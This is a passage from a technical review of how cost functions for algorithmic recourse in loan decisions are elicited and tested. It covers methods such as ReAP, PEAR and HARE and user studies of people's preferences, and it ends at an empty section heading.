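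Fang and colleagues list two common ways to fix the constant, and neither gives usable weights here. If the β values must add up to zero, the weights are (1.33, −0.67, −0.67). Two of them are negative, and scaling them to add up to 1 would mean dividing by zero. If feature 2 is the reference, with β₂ = 0, the weights are (2, 0, 0), and changing features 2 and 3 has zero cost.

The 2024 paper also has negative weights. The strengths (10, 3, 2, 1) give costs of −2.30, −1.10, −0.69 and 0, and the simulated β values between 0 and 1 give costs between −1 and 0. An optimiser that minimised the sum of these costs would recommend as many changes as possible.

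One possible remedy is to use w = e^(−β), the inverse of the strength. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes that adding a constant to β only multiplies the strengths by a constant. The weights e^(−β) are always positive, and the unknown constant multiplies the whole cost, so the best change stays the same. In the three-feature example, feature 1 has 7.4 times the weight of each of the others, so changing features 2 and 3 is easier than changing feature 1, whatever the constant.

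This remedy is inferred from the algebra, and none of these papers tests it. It assumes that if three out of four people call one feature harder than another, it is three times as costly. It can also contradict the averaging rule. With strengths (10, 3, 2, 1), the first option in the ranking example costs 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the second costs 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83, so the second is now easier.

Another assumption is that people compare total costs and make random errors of a fixed typical size. The weights are then −β + k, where k has a true value that comparisons of single features cannot reveal but a comparison of one change with two could. Starting from weights (3, 1, 1), changing feature 1 costs 3 + k, and changing features 2 and 3 costs 2 + 2k. If people are evenly split between these options, k = 1 and the weights are (4, 2, 2). This is also an inference, and the simulations of whole recourses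 could not test it because all the recourses in a comparison changed the same number of features.

### The size of the change

Whether income is easier to change than loan amount depends on the size of each change. Raising income by £500 may be easier than borrowing £5,000 less, while raising it by £20,000 is probably harder. The 2020 paper adds a separate penalty for the size of the change, on the grounds that a rise of $5,000 is much easier than one of $50,000. But its feature costs still come from comparisons that don't specify size, so people may have different changes in mind when they answer.

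In the formula w_d|δ_d|/range_d, the weight w_d is the cost of a change across the feature's whole range. Few people can judge how hard it would be to go from the lowest income in the data to the highest, so it would be better to ask about changes the applicant might actually make.

Suppose a loan applicant finds a £3,000 rise in income twice as hard as a £2,000 cut in her loan. If the cut costs 1, the rise costs 2. With an l1 cost, each extra pound of income then costs 2/3,000 and each pound off the loan costs 1/2,000, whatever the features' ranges are. If incomes span £30,000 and loans span £10,000, a formula that divides each change by its feature's range needs weights of 20 for income and 5 for the loan. These weights differ by a factor of four, although she judged one change only twice as hard as the other. An analyst who entered her answer directly as weights of 2 and 1 would set the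 cost of raising income too low relative to the cost of cutting the loan.

These weights hold for changes of other sizes only if each extra unit of change is equally difficult. Checking this requires asking people about changes of several sizes in the same feature. The questions should also state the starting point, since an extra £3,000 may be harder to earn for someone on £20,000 than for someone on £60,000.

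## Learning a person's cost function by asking questions

Comparisons of single features can't reveal pairwise costs, and they leave an unknown constant in the weights. An applicant can instead compare whole recourses, each of which would get her approved. Methods based on these comparisons need an assumed form for her cost function, a way to choose which recourses to show her, and a way to make a recommendation while her costs are known only roughly.

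### One answer as an inequality

Nguyen and colleagues use a method called ReAP to learn each person's cost matrix Q. In each round, the applicant sees two profiles that the model approves and says which she would rather reach. If the profiles require the changes δ_i and δ_j and she prefers the first, then

δ_iᵀQδ_i ≤ δ_jᵀQδ_j + ε.

The small margin ε allows for errors of judgement, and an answer of "no preference" gives the inequality in both directions. The formula is quadratic in the changes, but the analyst knows those, so the inequality is linear in the only unknowns, the entries of Q.

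Suppose that the applicant in the toy problem has to choose between (2, 0) and (1, 1.5), which both raise her score by the required 6 points. The first costs 4q₁₁ and the second costs q₁₁ + 3q₁₂ + 2.25q₂₂. If she prefers the first and ε is zero, then

q₁₁ ≤ q₁₂ + 0.75q₂₂.

She may have chosen (2, 0) because feature 1 is easy to change (a low q₁₁), because feature 2 is hard to change (a high q₂₂), or because the two are hard to change together (a high q₁₂). One answer doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Asking her to choose between (2, 0) and (0, 3) would help, because that comparison doesn't involve q₁₂.

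Doubling every entry of Q would not change any of her answers, so the scale of Q is arbitrary. Nguyen and colleagues limit the scale by requiring that the cost of any change be at most its squared Euclidean length, which means that I − Q must be positive semidefinite.

### The central matrix and the next question

Many matrices fit the first few answers. As its estimate, ReAP takes the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set of remaining matrices, where the distance between two matrices is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Finding this centre is a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex problem in which some matrices must be positive semidefinite. A ball of radius r around Q fits if:

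- Q − rI and (1 − r)I − Q are both positive semidefinite
- ⟨Q, M⟩ + r‖M‖ ≤ ε for every answer, with M = δ_iδ_iᵀ − δ_jδ_jᵀ

Here ⟨Q, M⟩ is the cost of the preferred option minus the cost of the other, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries.

Before the applicant answers any questions, the centre is I/2, which gives the same advice as the squared l2 cost, (1.38, 0.92). After she chooses (2, 0) over (1, 1.5), the centre is about [0.29, 0.12; 0.12, 0.71] and the advice becomes (1.86, 0.21). If she had chosen (1, 1.5) instead, the advice would have become (1.08, 1.38).

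In Theorem 3.1, Nguyen and colleagues leave r out of the program's first condition, so only the centre, not the whole ball around it, has to satisfy the limits on Q. Without any answers, r could grow forever. With the one answer above, the printed program gives [0.07, 0.25; 0.25, 0.93]. This matrix is at the edge of the set, and it gives the change (2.43, −0.65) zero cost. The starting point the paper states, I/2, agrees with the full conditions, so the mistake may be only in the printed theorem.

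ReAP next asks about the pair of profiles whose dividing line, ⟨Q, M⟩ = 0, passes closest to the centre of the set, so that either answer removes a large part of it. With the centre at I/2, the line for (2, 0) and (1, 1.5) is 0.09 away and the line for (2, 0) and (0, 3) is 0.25 away, so ReAP would ask about the first pair. Checking every pair took over 40 seconds with 10,000 profiles. Nguyen and colleagues therefore sort the profiles by estimated cost and check only neighbouring ones, since the answer is usually hardest to predict when two profiles have similar costs.

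They say choosing questions by this rule leads to faster learning than choosing them at random, but their figures don't support the claim. They score each estimate by how highly its top-ranked profiles rank under the person's true costs, with 0 as the best score. On the German credit data, the score fell from 0.13 to 0.07 over ten chosen questions and from 0.26 to 0.15 over ten random ones. Both runs start from I/2, so they should have had the same score before the first question. The score also fell by more with random questions on all three datasets they compared.

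### Worst-case costs and inconsistent answers

Instead of relying on the centre, ReAP can guard against every matrix that remains. It then minimises

ℓ(x) + λ max_Q δᵀQδ,

where ℓ(x) is a penalty for missing the wanted decision and the maximum is over the remaining matrices. This protects the applicant from advice that looks easy under the estimate but could be very hard for her.

A weakness of this approach is that an answer may not reduce the lowest worst-case cost, as the toy problem shows. Before any questions, the worst-case cost of a change is its squared length, so the best advice is (1.38, 0.92), with a worst-case cost of 2.77. Once the applicant has chosen (2, 0) over (1, 1.5), the worst-case cost of (2, 0) falls from 4 to 3.25, because (2, 0) can't cost her more than the option she rejected. But (1.38, 0.92) still has a worst-case cost of 2.77, and no other change has a lower one,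 although a few changes nearer to (2, 0) now tie with it.

More answers would not change this if every option raises the score by exactly 6 points. With a = (3, 2), the matrix aaᵀ/13 gives all such options the same cost, 36/13 or 2.77, so it stays in the set whatever the applicant answers. Strictly, the matrices that stay in the set are positive definite ones very close to it. Real approved profiles exceed the threshold by different amounts, so the result doesn't apply exactly to ReAP. Even so, an analyst who uses worst-case costs should check that the applicant's answers affect the advice she receives.

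People may also give circular answers, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nguyen and colleagues say that no matrix then fits all the answers. Some do if the margin ε is positive, but their costs may be so small that every difference falls within ε, which makes them useless for learning about the person. The proposed remedy lets the program ignore up to a fixed share of the answers. This adds a 0-or-1 variable for each answer, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the leading solvers do not support semidefinite programs with such variables.

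### ReAP's results with simulated applicants

Nguyen and colleagues tested ReAP on one synthetic dataset and seven real ones. They drew ten true cost matrices at random and used them to answer five questions per applicant. They compared ReAP's single-step advice with that of DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method, and its multi-step advice with that of FACE, which looks for a path from the applicant to an approved person through similar people in the data. The table gives the mean cost under the true matrix.

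| Dataset | DiCE | Wachter and colleagues | ReAP, single step | FACE | ReAP, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| German credit | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Bank | 1.43 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| Student | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Adult (census) | 2.89 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
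| Give Me Some Credit | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

For single steps, ReAP had a lower cost than the method of Wachter and colleagues on five datasets and the same cost, to two decimals, on three. Its paths cost less than FACE's on every dataset except Give Me Some Credit. These path costs are a doubtful measure of effort because they sum a quadratic cost over the steps. Splitting one step into two equal steps along the same line halves the cost, so a plan can look easier merely because it has more steps.

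Five questions can't determine a whole cost matrix Q. With ten features, Q has 55 free entries, but five choices between two options have only 32 possible outcomes. ReAP can still improve the advice because a recommendation depends on much less than the whole matrix. For a linear model, it depends only on the proportions between the ten entries of Q⁻¹a.

The simulated applicants also suit the method, because their costs are quadratic and their answers follow from those costs. A matrix Q drawn at random in this way usually gives some combination of changes a cost of almost zero, so learning about Q can lead to much lower-cost recommendations. The experiments show that the procedure works if its assumptions hold, but they do not show how much it would reduce a real applicant's costs.

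### PEAR and the order of actions

De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, introduced an earlier interactive method, PEAR. It recommends a sequence of actions, each of which changes one feature. Changing feature k from s_k to s_k′ costs

w_k|s_k′ − s_k| + Σ_j w_jk s_j,

where the sum runs over the features with a causal link to feature k. The analyst supplies the links, and the method learns the weights. An applicant's present job can thus affect how hard it is for her to get a raise. The second term doesn't depend on the size of the change, so it acts as a start-up cost.

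In De Toni and colleagues' example, two features both start at 1, with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5 and a link weight w₁₂ = 1. Raising feature 1 to 2 costs 1, and raising feature 2 to 2 costs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Doing both costs 2.5 if feature 2 comes first, but 3.5 if feature 1 comes first, because the higher value of feature 1 then adds to the cost of changing feature 2. With a negative link weight, a higher value of feature 1 would reduce that cost, as when a degree makes a better-paid job easier to get. Unlike the causal models discussed earlier, PEAR assumes that an action changes only its own feature, though it can affect the cost of later actions through the links.

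PEAR starts with a probability distribution over the weights. In each round, the applicant picks her favourite from a set of two to four plans. PEAR then raises the probability of weights that give her choice a low cost, while allowing for some mistakes in her choices. It chooses each set so that the plan she picks should have the lowest possible expected cost, which gives her a good chance of seeing a plan she likes before the questions end.

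De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on the census data and Give Me Some Credit, again with simulated people. They measured how much excess cost remained after ten questions, on a scale where 0% is the cost of the ideal plan and 100% is the cost of a plan based on average weights. With four options and error-free answers, about 9% remained on the census data and 15% on the credit data. With two options and noisy answers, the figures were 40% and 45%. They conclude that PEAR's plans cost at least 50% less than impersonal ones, but these figures measure the reduction in excess cost, not total cost.

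With noisy answers, PEAR also had lower mean total costs than FARE, the non-personalised method it builds on. The means were 147 against 286 on the census data, and 100 against 162 on the credit data. Not all of this gain comes from learning personal weights, because FARE looks for short plans and doesn't minimise cost.

PEAR needs the causal links in advance, but errors in them had a limited effect. Removing every link raised its mean cost by 18% on the census data and 6% on the credit data. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning one weight per feature.

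De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that recourse methods should be tested on real users. *Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study in which 12 people played fictional loan applicants, using a PEAR-inspired interface and one modelled on GAM Coach. Participants' ratings of the two interfaces did not differ significantly, and the study did not check whether the learned costs were right.

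### When the true cost has a different form

Nguyen and colleagues also compared ReAP with PEAR when the true cost was the plain l1 distance. Each method used ten questions with two options each. On the census data, the resulting paths had mean l1 costs of 1.76 for ReAP and 1.78 for PEAR, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.44). On Give Me Some Credit, ReAP had the lower mean cost, at 0.81 against 0.96 for PEAR (p = 0.0015).

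Nguyen and colleagues present this as a test of which method performs better under a cost function that neither assumes. That is true of ReAP, since no quadratic cost equals l1. But PEAR's formula becomes the l1 cost if every link weight is 0 and every feature weight is 1, so PEAR could have represented the true cost. Its higher cost on the credit data must have another cause, such as too few questions or a poor starting distribution, which had randomly chosen means. ReAP began with equal weights on all features, as in the true cost. Nguyen and colleagues also wrote their own version of PEAR and replaced its search with a path search like FACE's. The result is mildly encouraging for ReAP, but it doesn't show that a quadratic form is generally more robust.

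*HARE* (Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues, 2025) finds a recourse without estimating a cost function, which avoids assuming a wrong form for it. It starts with a recourse from any existing method, generates varied alternatives around it, and moves each one as close to the applicant's current profile as the model's decision allows. The applicant then compares the alternatives two at a time, and the winner becomes the starting point for the next round.

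Kancheti and colleagues gave each simulated person a hidden ideal recourse and up to 30 questions. In one set of runs on the census data, the mean distance from the ideal fell from 0.93 to 0.58 over five rounds, while choosing winners at random gave 1.01. The simulated people always preferred the option nearer to their ideal, so even this test assumed that preferences have a simple geometric form. Because HARE doesn't learn a cost function, it has to ask again if the bank changes its model, whereas ReAP and PEAR can reuse what they have learned.

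### Offering a set instead of learning the cost

Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, do without the questions. They assume that the applicant will pick the cheapest option from whatever set she receives, and they choose the set to suit many plausible cost functions. For M sampled cost functions C₁, …, C_M, the expected minimum cost of a set S is

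EMC(S) = (1/M) Σ_m min_{x∈S} C_m(x̄, x).

The table gives the cost of three solutions to the toy problem under two sampled l1 cost functions, one with weights (1, 3) and the other with weights (3, 1).

| Change | Weights (1, 3) | Weights (3, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1.5) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

If the bank can offer two options, the best pair is (2, 0) and (0, 3), with an expected minimum cost of (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. Replacing (0, 3) with the compromise (1, 1.5) raises this to 3.25, even though the compromise has a lower average cost than (0, 3). The criterion favors options that suit someone very well. PEAR uses the same quantity to choose its questions, since the set most likely to contain a low-cost plan is also informative to ask about.

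Yadav and colleagues build each sampled cost function from singleton costs. They randomly choose which features the person is willing to change and the person's preferences among them. The cost of each change is a random mixture of its percentile shift and the number of steps it takes, such as two steps from high school to a master's degree.

Each method got 5,000 queries to the model and produced ten options. A simulated person counts as covered if at least one option is possible for her, and as satisfied if the lowest-cost option has a cost below 1, the cost of one maximally difficult change.

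| Method | Census, satisfied | Census, covered | COMPAS, satisfied | COMPAS, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.5% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| FACE | 25.3% | 35.0% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Ustun and colleagues | 49.9% | 56.9% | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| Expected minimum cost | 75.8% | 79.2% | 83.7% | 83.7% |

The sampled cost functions and the simulated people came from the same distribution, which favours the new method. DiCE did badly largely because its options changed about half of the features on average, and an option is useless if it changes even one feature that the person can't change. Using different cost types (percentile and step) for sampling and testing made little difference, but the preferences among features still came from the same procedure.

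In another test, Yadav and colleagues ran the same basic search on the census data with different objectives. The search satisfied 49.8% of people when it used expected minimum cost, 10.1% with sparsity and 9.7% with proximity. The gap probably overstates the advantage of expected minimum cost, because the search evidently optimized sparsity poorly. It found less sparse options when optimizing for sparsity than when optimizing for expected minimum cost.

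They also asked three students to act as 100 simulated people with stated preferences. The students preferred the new method's advice in 57% of cases and Ustun and colleagues' advice in 25%. This suggests that the sampled costs make sense to people, but the students were judging the advice by someone else's preferences.

### What each method needs from the applicant

| Method | Assumed cost | What she does | What the method learns |
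|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | Quadratic, with pairwise costs | Makes 5 to 10 choices between two profiles | An estimate of Q, up to scale, and a set of matrices that fit her answers |
| PEAR | Weighted l1, plus terms for known causal links | Makes about 10 choices among two to four plans | A probability distribution over her weights |
| HARE | None | Makes up to 30 comparisons | A recourse she likes, but no cost function |
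| Expected minimum cost | Singleton costs from a distribution the analyst chooses | Picks from one final set | Nothing about her costs before she picks |

A well-chosen set of options may be enough for an applicant who will use the system once. Yadav and colleagues found that three options gave most of the benefit of ten. Asking her questions is more worthwhile if her preferences are unusual, because a set designed for plausible cost functions may contain nothing that suits her. ReAP is the only one of the four that can learn a general pairwise cost, but it has to infer the most from each answer.

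Budde and colleagues object that methods which learn costs may start with recommendations the person can't carry out. This is a problem for ReAP because its cap on Q rules out an infinite cost. An applicant who can't move house might therefore have to choose between two profiles that both require moving. The objection applies less to the method of Yadav and colleagues, which lets people specify which features they are willing to change. ReAP could also ask about hard constraints first and remove the profiles that violate them.

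A bank with records of how its customers' circumstances changed over time could also start with better guesses about an applicant's costs. *Follow the Herd* (2026) sets the cost of a move to the negative logarithm of its probability, given the person's current state. Such records describe actual changes, but a common change is not always easy, and the typical customer may differ from the applicant. PEAR can take its starting distribution from population data, and the applicant's answers could then correct the estimate.

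## Whether the costs predict what people choose

A cost function for recourse predicts that a person will prefer the lower-cost of two recourses that would both win approval. Researchers can't test this with simulated applicants, because the applicants' answers follow whatever cost the researchers gave them. Only a few studies have tested it with people, and those people were responding to imaginary decisions.

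### Distance and willingness to act

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan, had no other loans and earned less than ¥10 million a year. Each imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their income and submitted their own details on 16 features, such as education, job position and working hours. Two weeks later, everyone received a rejection and five plans for reversing it.

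Each plan was the profile of a real person whose income was at least a third higher than the participant's. One plan changed as few features as possible and another had the smallest range-scaled l1 distance. The researchers drew the other three at random to get a spread of distances.

Participants gave each plan two ratings from 1 ("strongly no") to 7 ("strongly yes"), one for whether it was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and one for whether they would carry it out. Tominaga and colleagues fitted a curve of rating against distance, allowing each person a different baseline and slope. The F tests in the table check whether the curve is flat. The paper gives no correlation coefficients.

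| Question | Average rating | Number of changed features | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable explanation? | 3.3 | F = 0.00, p = 1.00 | F = 0.89, p = 0.35 |
| Would you carry it out? | 2.6 | F = 18.46, p < 0.001 | F = 20.81, p < 0.001 |

Distance had no detectable effect on whether people found a plan reasonable as an explanation. People were most willing to act on plans with the smallest changes, and their willingness fell as the distance grew, then levelled off.

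The result for explanations is weak evidence about cost functions, because none of the plans gave the real reason for the rejection. The imaginary bank turned down every loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and the researchers had deliberately left income out of the 16 features. One participant, whose plan was to telework slightly more, wrote "Almost same" and gave it the lowest rating. Others found long plans convincing, including one who had received ten changes and wrote "Because I realize how much I'm not enough". The short plans may have seemed poor explanations because they were wrong rather than because they were short. A follow-up paper, *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025), proposes an objective that accounts for how relevant each feature is to the decision.

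The result for action partly supports the usual assumption, since people were most willing to carry out the smallest changes. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. The average rating was 2.6, so many participants were close to the bottom of the scale, and someone who answers "strongly no" to a plan with seven changes can't give a lower rating to one with twelve. The curve would also flatten if people had a limit beyond which they would not act at all. In either case, an analyst can't use distance to choose between two long plans.

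Tominaga and colleagues tried to remove impossible plans by asking people whether each change was "impossible for you to implement", but this removed only 72 of the 1,810 ratings. One of the remaining plans had an ordinary employee become company president, so the question's negative wording may have confused people. Some low ratings may therefore reflect impossible changes rather than distance.

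The individual baselines and slopes were significant in all four models. The same distance deterred some people more than others, which an unweighted cost cannot represent.

### Fixed weights and personal weights

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* tests whether weighting the features helps a cost predict what people choose. In its pilot, 20 crowd workers saw 20 rejected loan applications, each with two possible recourses. The five features were income, credit score, loan amount, education and type of employment. One recourse had the lower unweighted cost, Σ|δ_d|/range_d, and the other had the lower weighted cost, based on a single set of difficulty weights that the researchers chose themselves.

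Participants took the recourse favoured by the fixed weights 36.29% of the time and the one favoured by the plain cost 63.81% of the time. Because every question set the two costs against each other, these are one result stated in two ways. (They add up to 100.1%, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

Plain proximity predicted 63.81% of people's choices on questions where it disagreed with one particular set of weights. The paper takes this as a sign that plain proximity has limited value, but the survey left out every pair in which one recourse was better on both costs, where choices should be easier to predict. The results show more clearly that weights based on the researchers' guesses about difficulty did worse than no weights. The number of changed features did slightly better than either cost, matching about 69% of choices.

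The participants' comments help explain why the fixed weights failed. The weights treated moving from a private employer to a government job as harder than borrowing less, but one participant preferred the job change. Two participants whose rankings the paper prints both ranked loan amount as the easiest feature to change, but one ranked credit score second and the other ranked it last.

The main study therefore estimated separate weights for each person. It recruited 43 people, mostly through university mailing lists and personal contacts, and 41 of them completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between two recourses for each of 25 imaginary loan rejections, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers. In the second, they answered 15 new questions, each a choice between a recourse with the lower plain cost and one with the lower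 cost under their own weights.

Participants chose the recourse favoured by their own learned weights 80.2% of the time. The share was above 80% for 22 of the 41 people and at least 70% for 31. Only two people chose the other recourse more often, and they followed their weights in 40% of cases.

This is the best evidence so far that a cost function can predict choices. The weights came from one interview and the choices from another, so the model was tested on data that had not been used to fit it. The result also suggests that people's preferences were fairly stable between the two interviews.

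The paper doesn't show how much of the success came from making the weights personal. A natural control would be to predict each person's choices from weights fitted to everyone else's answers. If most people find it easiest to borrow less, these pooled weights might do nearly as well. The paper does compare personal weights with global ones, which matched only 40–60% of choices for most participants. But the global weights came from feature rankings in the pilot, not from a model fitted to the same interviews.

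Another team also couldn't reproduce the weights from the paper alone. The researchers use a prior centred on zero. If its variance is the same for every feature, the fitted β values add up to exactly zero, so the final step of scaling the weights to add up to 1 can't be done. The actual calculation must have differed in some way from this description.

Fitting personal weights also requires many answers from each person. Language models can supply extra comparisons, as in the benchmark of Kenny and colleagues, but a model that has no information about the applicant can't predict whether she would rather change jobs or borrow less.

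### Changes that people refuse

Some participants in the pilot chose a recourse only because the other one was unacceptable to them. In the main study, interviewers investigated this by asking each person nine more questions. For example, a participant might prefer raising her monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500 over cutting her loan from $10,000 to $9,000. The interviewer would then raise the income target to $6,000, $6,500 and so on, until she either switched to the smaller loan or rejected both. If she switched, the interviewer would cut the loan further in the same way.

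Participants gave reasons for where they stopped. One would not accept a target credit score above 780, because reaching it "would require years of on-time payments". Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs.

The paper interprets these stopping points as acceptability thresholds, the largest change a person will accept in each feature. But people could switch from one option to the other without having a threshold, because an ordinary weighted cost also makes a large enough rise in income less attractive than a fixed cut in the loan. The only response such a cost doesn't predict is the rejection of both options.

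In 337 of the 369 sets of questions (91%), the participant found at least one of the two original options unacceptable. The other 32 ended in a switch between two acceptable options. When a method learns costs from forced choices, an applicant may have to pick between two recourses she would never follow, and her answer doesn't reveal that.

### Why weights cannot replace thresholds

A threshold changes the form of the cost. If m_d is the largest acceptable change in feature d, the cost becomes

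E(δ) = Σ w_d|δ_d|/range_d if |δ_d| ≤ m_d for every d, and infinite otherwise.

The toy problem, where 3δ₁ + 2δ₂ must equal 6, shows why no finite weight can replace a limit on how much a feature can change. Suppose that the applicant finds both features equally easy to change, but will not raise feature 1 by more than 1. Her best recourse is (1, 1.5). With l1 weights alone, the answer is (2, 0) if c₁/c₂ is below 1.5, which exceeds her limit, and (0, 3) if it is above 1.5, which leaves feature 1 unchanged even though she is willing to raise it by 1. If the ratio is exactly 1.5, (1, 1.5) has the same cost as every other point on the line from (2, 0) to (0, 3).

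A squared l2 cost with q₁₁ = 2.25 and q₂₂ = 1 gives (1, 1.5), but the solution grows in proportion to the required rise in the score. If she needed 12 points instead of 6, the same weights would give (2, 3), which breaks her limit again. Raising q₁₁ could bring that solution within her limit, but a large enough rise in the score would still break it.

An optimiser with finite weights would also return a recourse when none is acceptable, as it would with immutable features. This would happen, for example, if she also refused to raise feature 2 by more than 1.

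Thresholds are easy to add to the search because each is a hard constraint on a single feature. The cost remains convex and separable, and the median rule for axis-aligned trees still applies. The paper points out that the applicant can also state her limits directly, so nobody has to infer them from a long interview.

However, some stopping points mark a jump in effort rather than a true refusal. The participant who would have had to change jobs to earn 20% more might do so for a large enough loan. A finite start-up cost at that point would describe this better than an infinite one, though it would make the cost function non-convex and require a 0-or-1 variable.

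People may also reject both options because the total effort exceeds what the loan is worth to them. A cost with finite weights can represent this if the analyst adds an upper limit on the total. If people do have such a limit, the largest rise in income they accept should shrink when the recourse also requires other changes. The interviewers changed only one feature at a time, so their questions couldn't separate the two explanations.

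### The two-stage model and the rounding test

*Designing User-Centric Metrics* uses these results to build a two-stage model. A person first discards any recourse that exceeds one of her thresholds, then picks the remaining one with the lowest cost under her own weights. The paper reports that this model predicts choices with 84.4% accuracy.

That figure comes from the model correctly predicting 27 of the 32 cases in which both options were acceptable. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 68% to 93%, so the result is consistent with the 80.2% that personal weights achieved alone. It also reflects only the second stage, because the researchers left out every case in which a threshold would have removed an option.

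The researchers acknowledge that their model may be overfitted because they tested it on cases from the same study that suggested it, although its weights came from the earlier interview. The claim that the model improves on proximity by 34% has even weaker support. It appears to come from comparing the 84.4% with the pilot's 63%, but the pilot had different participants and its questions deliberately set two costs against each other.

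The study also tested whether people prefer round numbers, such as an income of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29. Participants chose the precise version in 49.26% of cases and the rounded one in 50.64%. One participant said they preferred "better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers".

The paper calls this strong evidence against a preference for round numbers, but the test could easily have missed a mild one. Rounding made some changes larger and others smaller, so people who cared only about effort would have chosen each version about half the time. The result does suggest that an analyst can round a recommendation for readability, provided the rounded values still lead to approval.

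All of this evidence comes from artificial loan data with five features, few enough for a participant to compare two recourses in full. With 30 features, people might rely more on the number of changes than on any weighted sum, but the study can't show whether they would.

### What people do when they can set the costs

Wang and colleagues observed people using GAM Coach, their tool for rating how hard each feature is to change. They recruited 50 crowd workers and analysed the 41 who got at least half of a tutorial quiz right. Each worker pretended to be a rejected loan applicant and used the tool until they were satisfied with at least one plan.

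The 41 participants chose 63 plans, which changed 2.1 features on average. Thirty-three people chose plans that the tool produced after they set some preferences, and the other eight chose plans based on the default costs. Of the 63 plans, 49 reflected at least one difficulty rating and 44 reflected a limit on a feature's range, so people used limits almost as often as ratings when both were available.

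People also disagreed sharply about how easy it is to change the loan amount. Six of the chosen plans came from settings that marked it "very easy to change" and nine from settings that marked it "impossible to change", so no single weight on loan amount could suit both groups.

Some of the reasons people gave don't fit a cost function that assigns a positive cost to every change. One participant chose to use less of their available credit because this "is good for me anyway". Such a function can give this change a low cost, but can't represent it as a benefit. Parmentier and Vidal's negative costs could represent that benefit.

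The study had no control group. People saw about 15 plans on average, and they may have chosen later ones simply because they had seen more plans by then. The study shows that people want to adjust the costs, but not that the adjusted costs predict their choices. People also needed some trial and error to get the settings right. Of those who rated a feature's difficulty, 28% changed the rating immediately afterwards, mostly to a more extreme level.

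Setting preferences takes time and attention, and the 12-person pilot studied this by comparing a guided interface with an exploratory one. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024, preprint) suggests that people value the freedom of the exploratory version until it starts to waste their time. One participant could express preferences in more detail there, but said that "it took too much time and confused me". The statistical support is poor because the correlations between time spent and ratings are very uncertain with so few participants. One is also printed as 2.6, although no correlation can exceed 1.

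How an explanation presents a change also affects people's judgement. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 165 crowd workers compared or rated explanations of loan decisions and of predictions that an employee would resign. Some explanations were counterfactuals from a search with a MAD-weighted l1 cost. Others, called directives, added the steps for reaching a counterfactual found in the same way. Participants judged the directives more actionable for loans (p = 0.003) and employees (p = 0.04). A cost computed from δ is the same for a counterfactual and a directive that lead to the same profile, so it can't account for this preference.

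Singh and colleagues stress that they measured perceived actionability and that nobody had to act on the advice. The same is true of the other studies here. De Toni and colleagues explain that better evidence is hard to get because a realistic test needs participants who feel unfairly treated by a decision about their own lives. Tominaga and colleagues came closest to such a test, as their participants wanted a car loan and supplied their own details.

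### What individual limits do to recourse

If people refuse many changes, a system that respects their limits has fewer recourses to offer. Budde and colleagues measure this effect with randomly sampled limits, so their results show the effects of such limits but not how common they are. In their semi-synthetic loan data, the changeable features are income, savings, loan amount and loan duration.

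The slower search accepts only plausible profiles, meaning those at least as likely as the person's present one under an estimated distribution of the data. It found recourse for far fewer people as the number of changeable features fell. The fast neural solver still found recourse for most people, but its profiles were less plausible.

| Features each person can change | Wins approval | Plausible profile | Mean l2 cost |
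|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 0.069 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 68.9% | 0.073 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 48.1% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 83.6% | 25.8% | 0.076 |

The mean cost hardly changes under limits, but it covers only people with a valid recommendation, so it can understate the harm. On real data from Give Me Some Credit, random limits cut the share of people who won approval from 88.0% to 75.3%, while the mean cost fell from 0.579 to 0.549, which would look like an improvement in a benchmark that reports only the mean cost. A limit can't lower the minimum cost of anyone's recourse, so the fall probably reflects a change in who still had recourse.

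Difficulty scores restrict the search less than outright limits do. Budde and colleagues gave each feature in the loan data a random score from 1 to 4 and tried several ways of turning the scores into weights. Without weights, the neural solver recommended changing a feature with the person's worst score in 82.9% of cases, and 84.1% of the new profiles were plausible. With weights that rose evenly with the score, it recommended such changes in only 17.8% of cases, but plausibility fell to 64.6%. Making the weights rise more steeply towards the highest scores lowered plausibility further, to 50.0%, and did not reduce the share of cases with such changes, which was 19.4%. At least 98% of people were approved under every setting.

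Even with weights, the solver sometimes recommends changing a person's hardest feature, so a questionnaire still needs a separate answer for "impossible". Applicants also need to understand that using this answer too freely may leave them with no recommendation.

### Differences between groups

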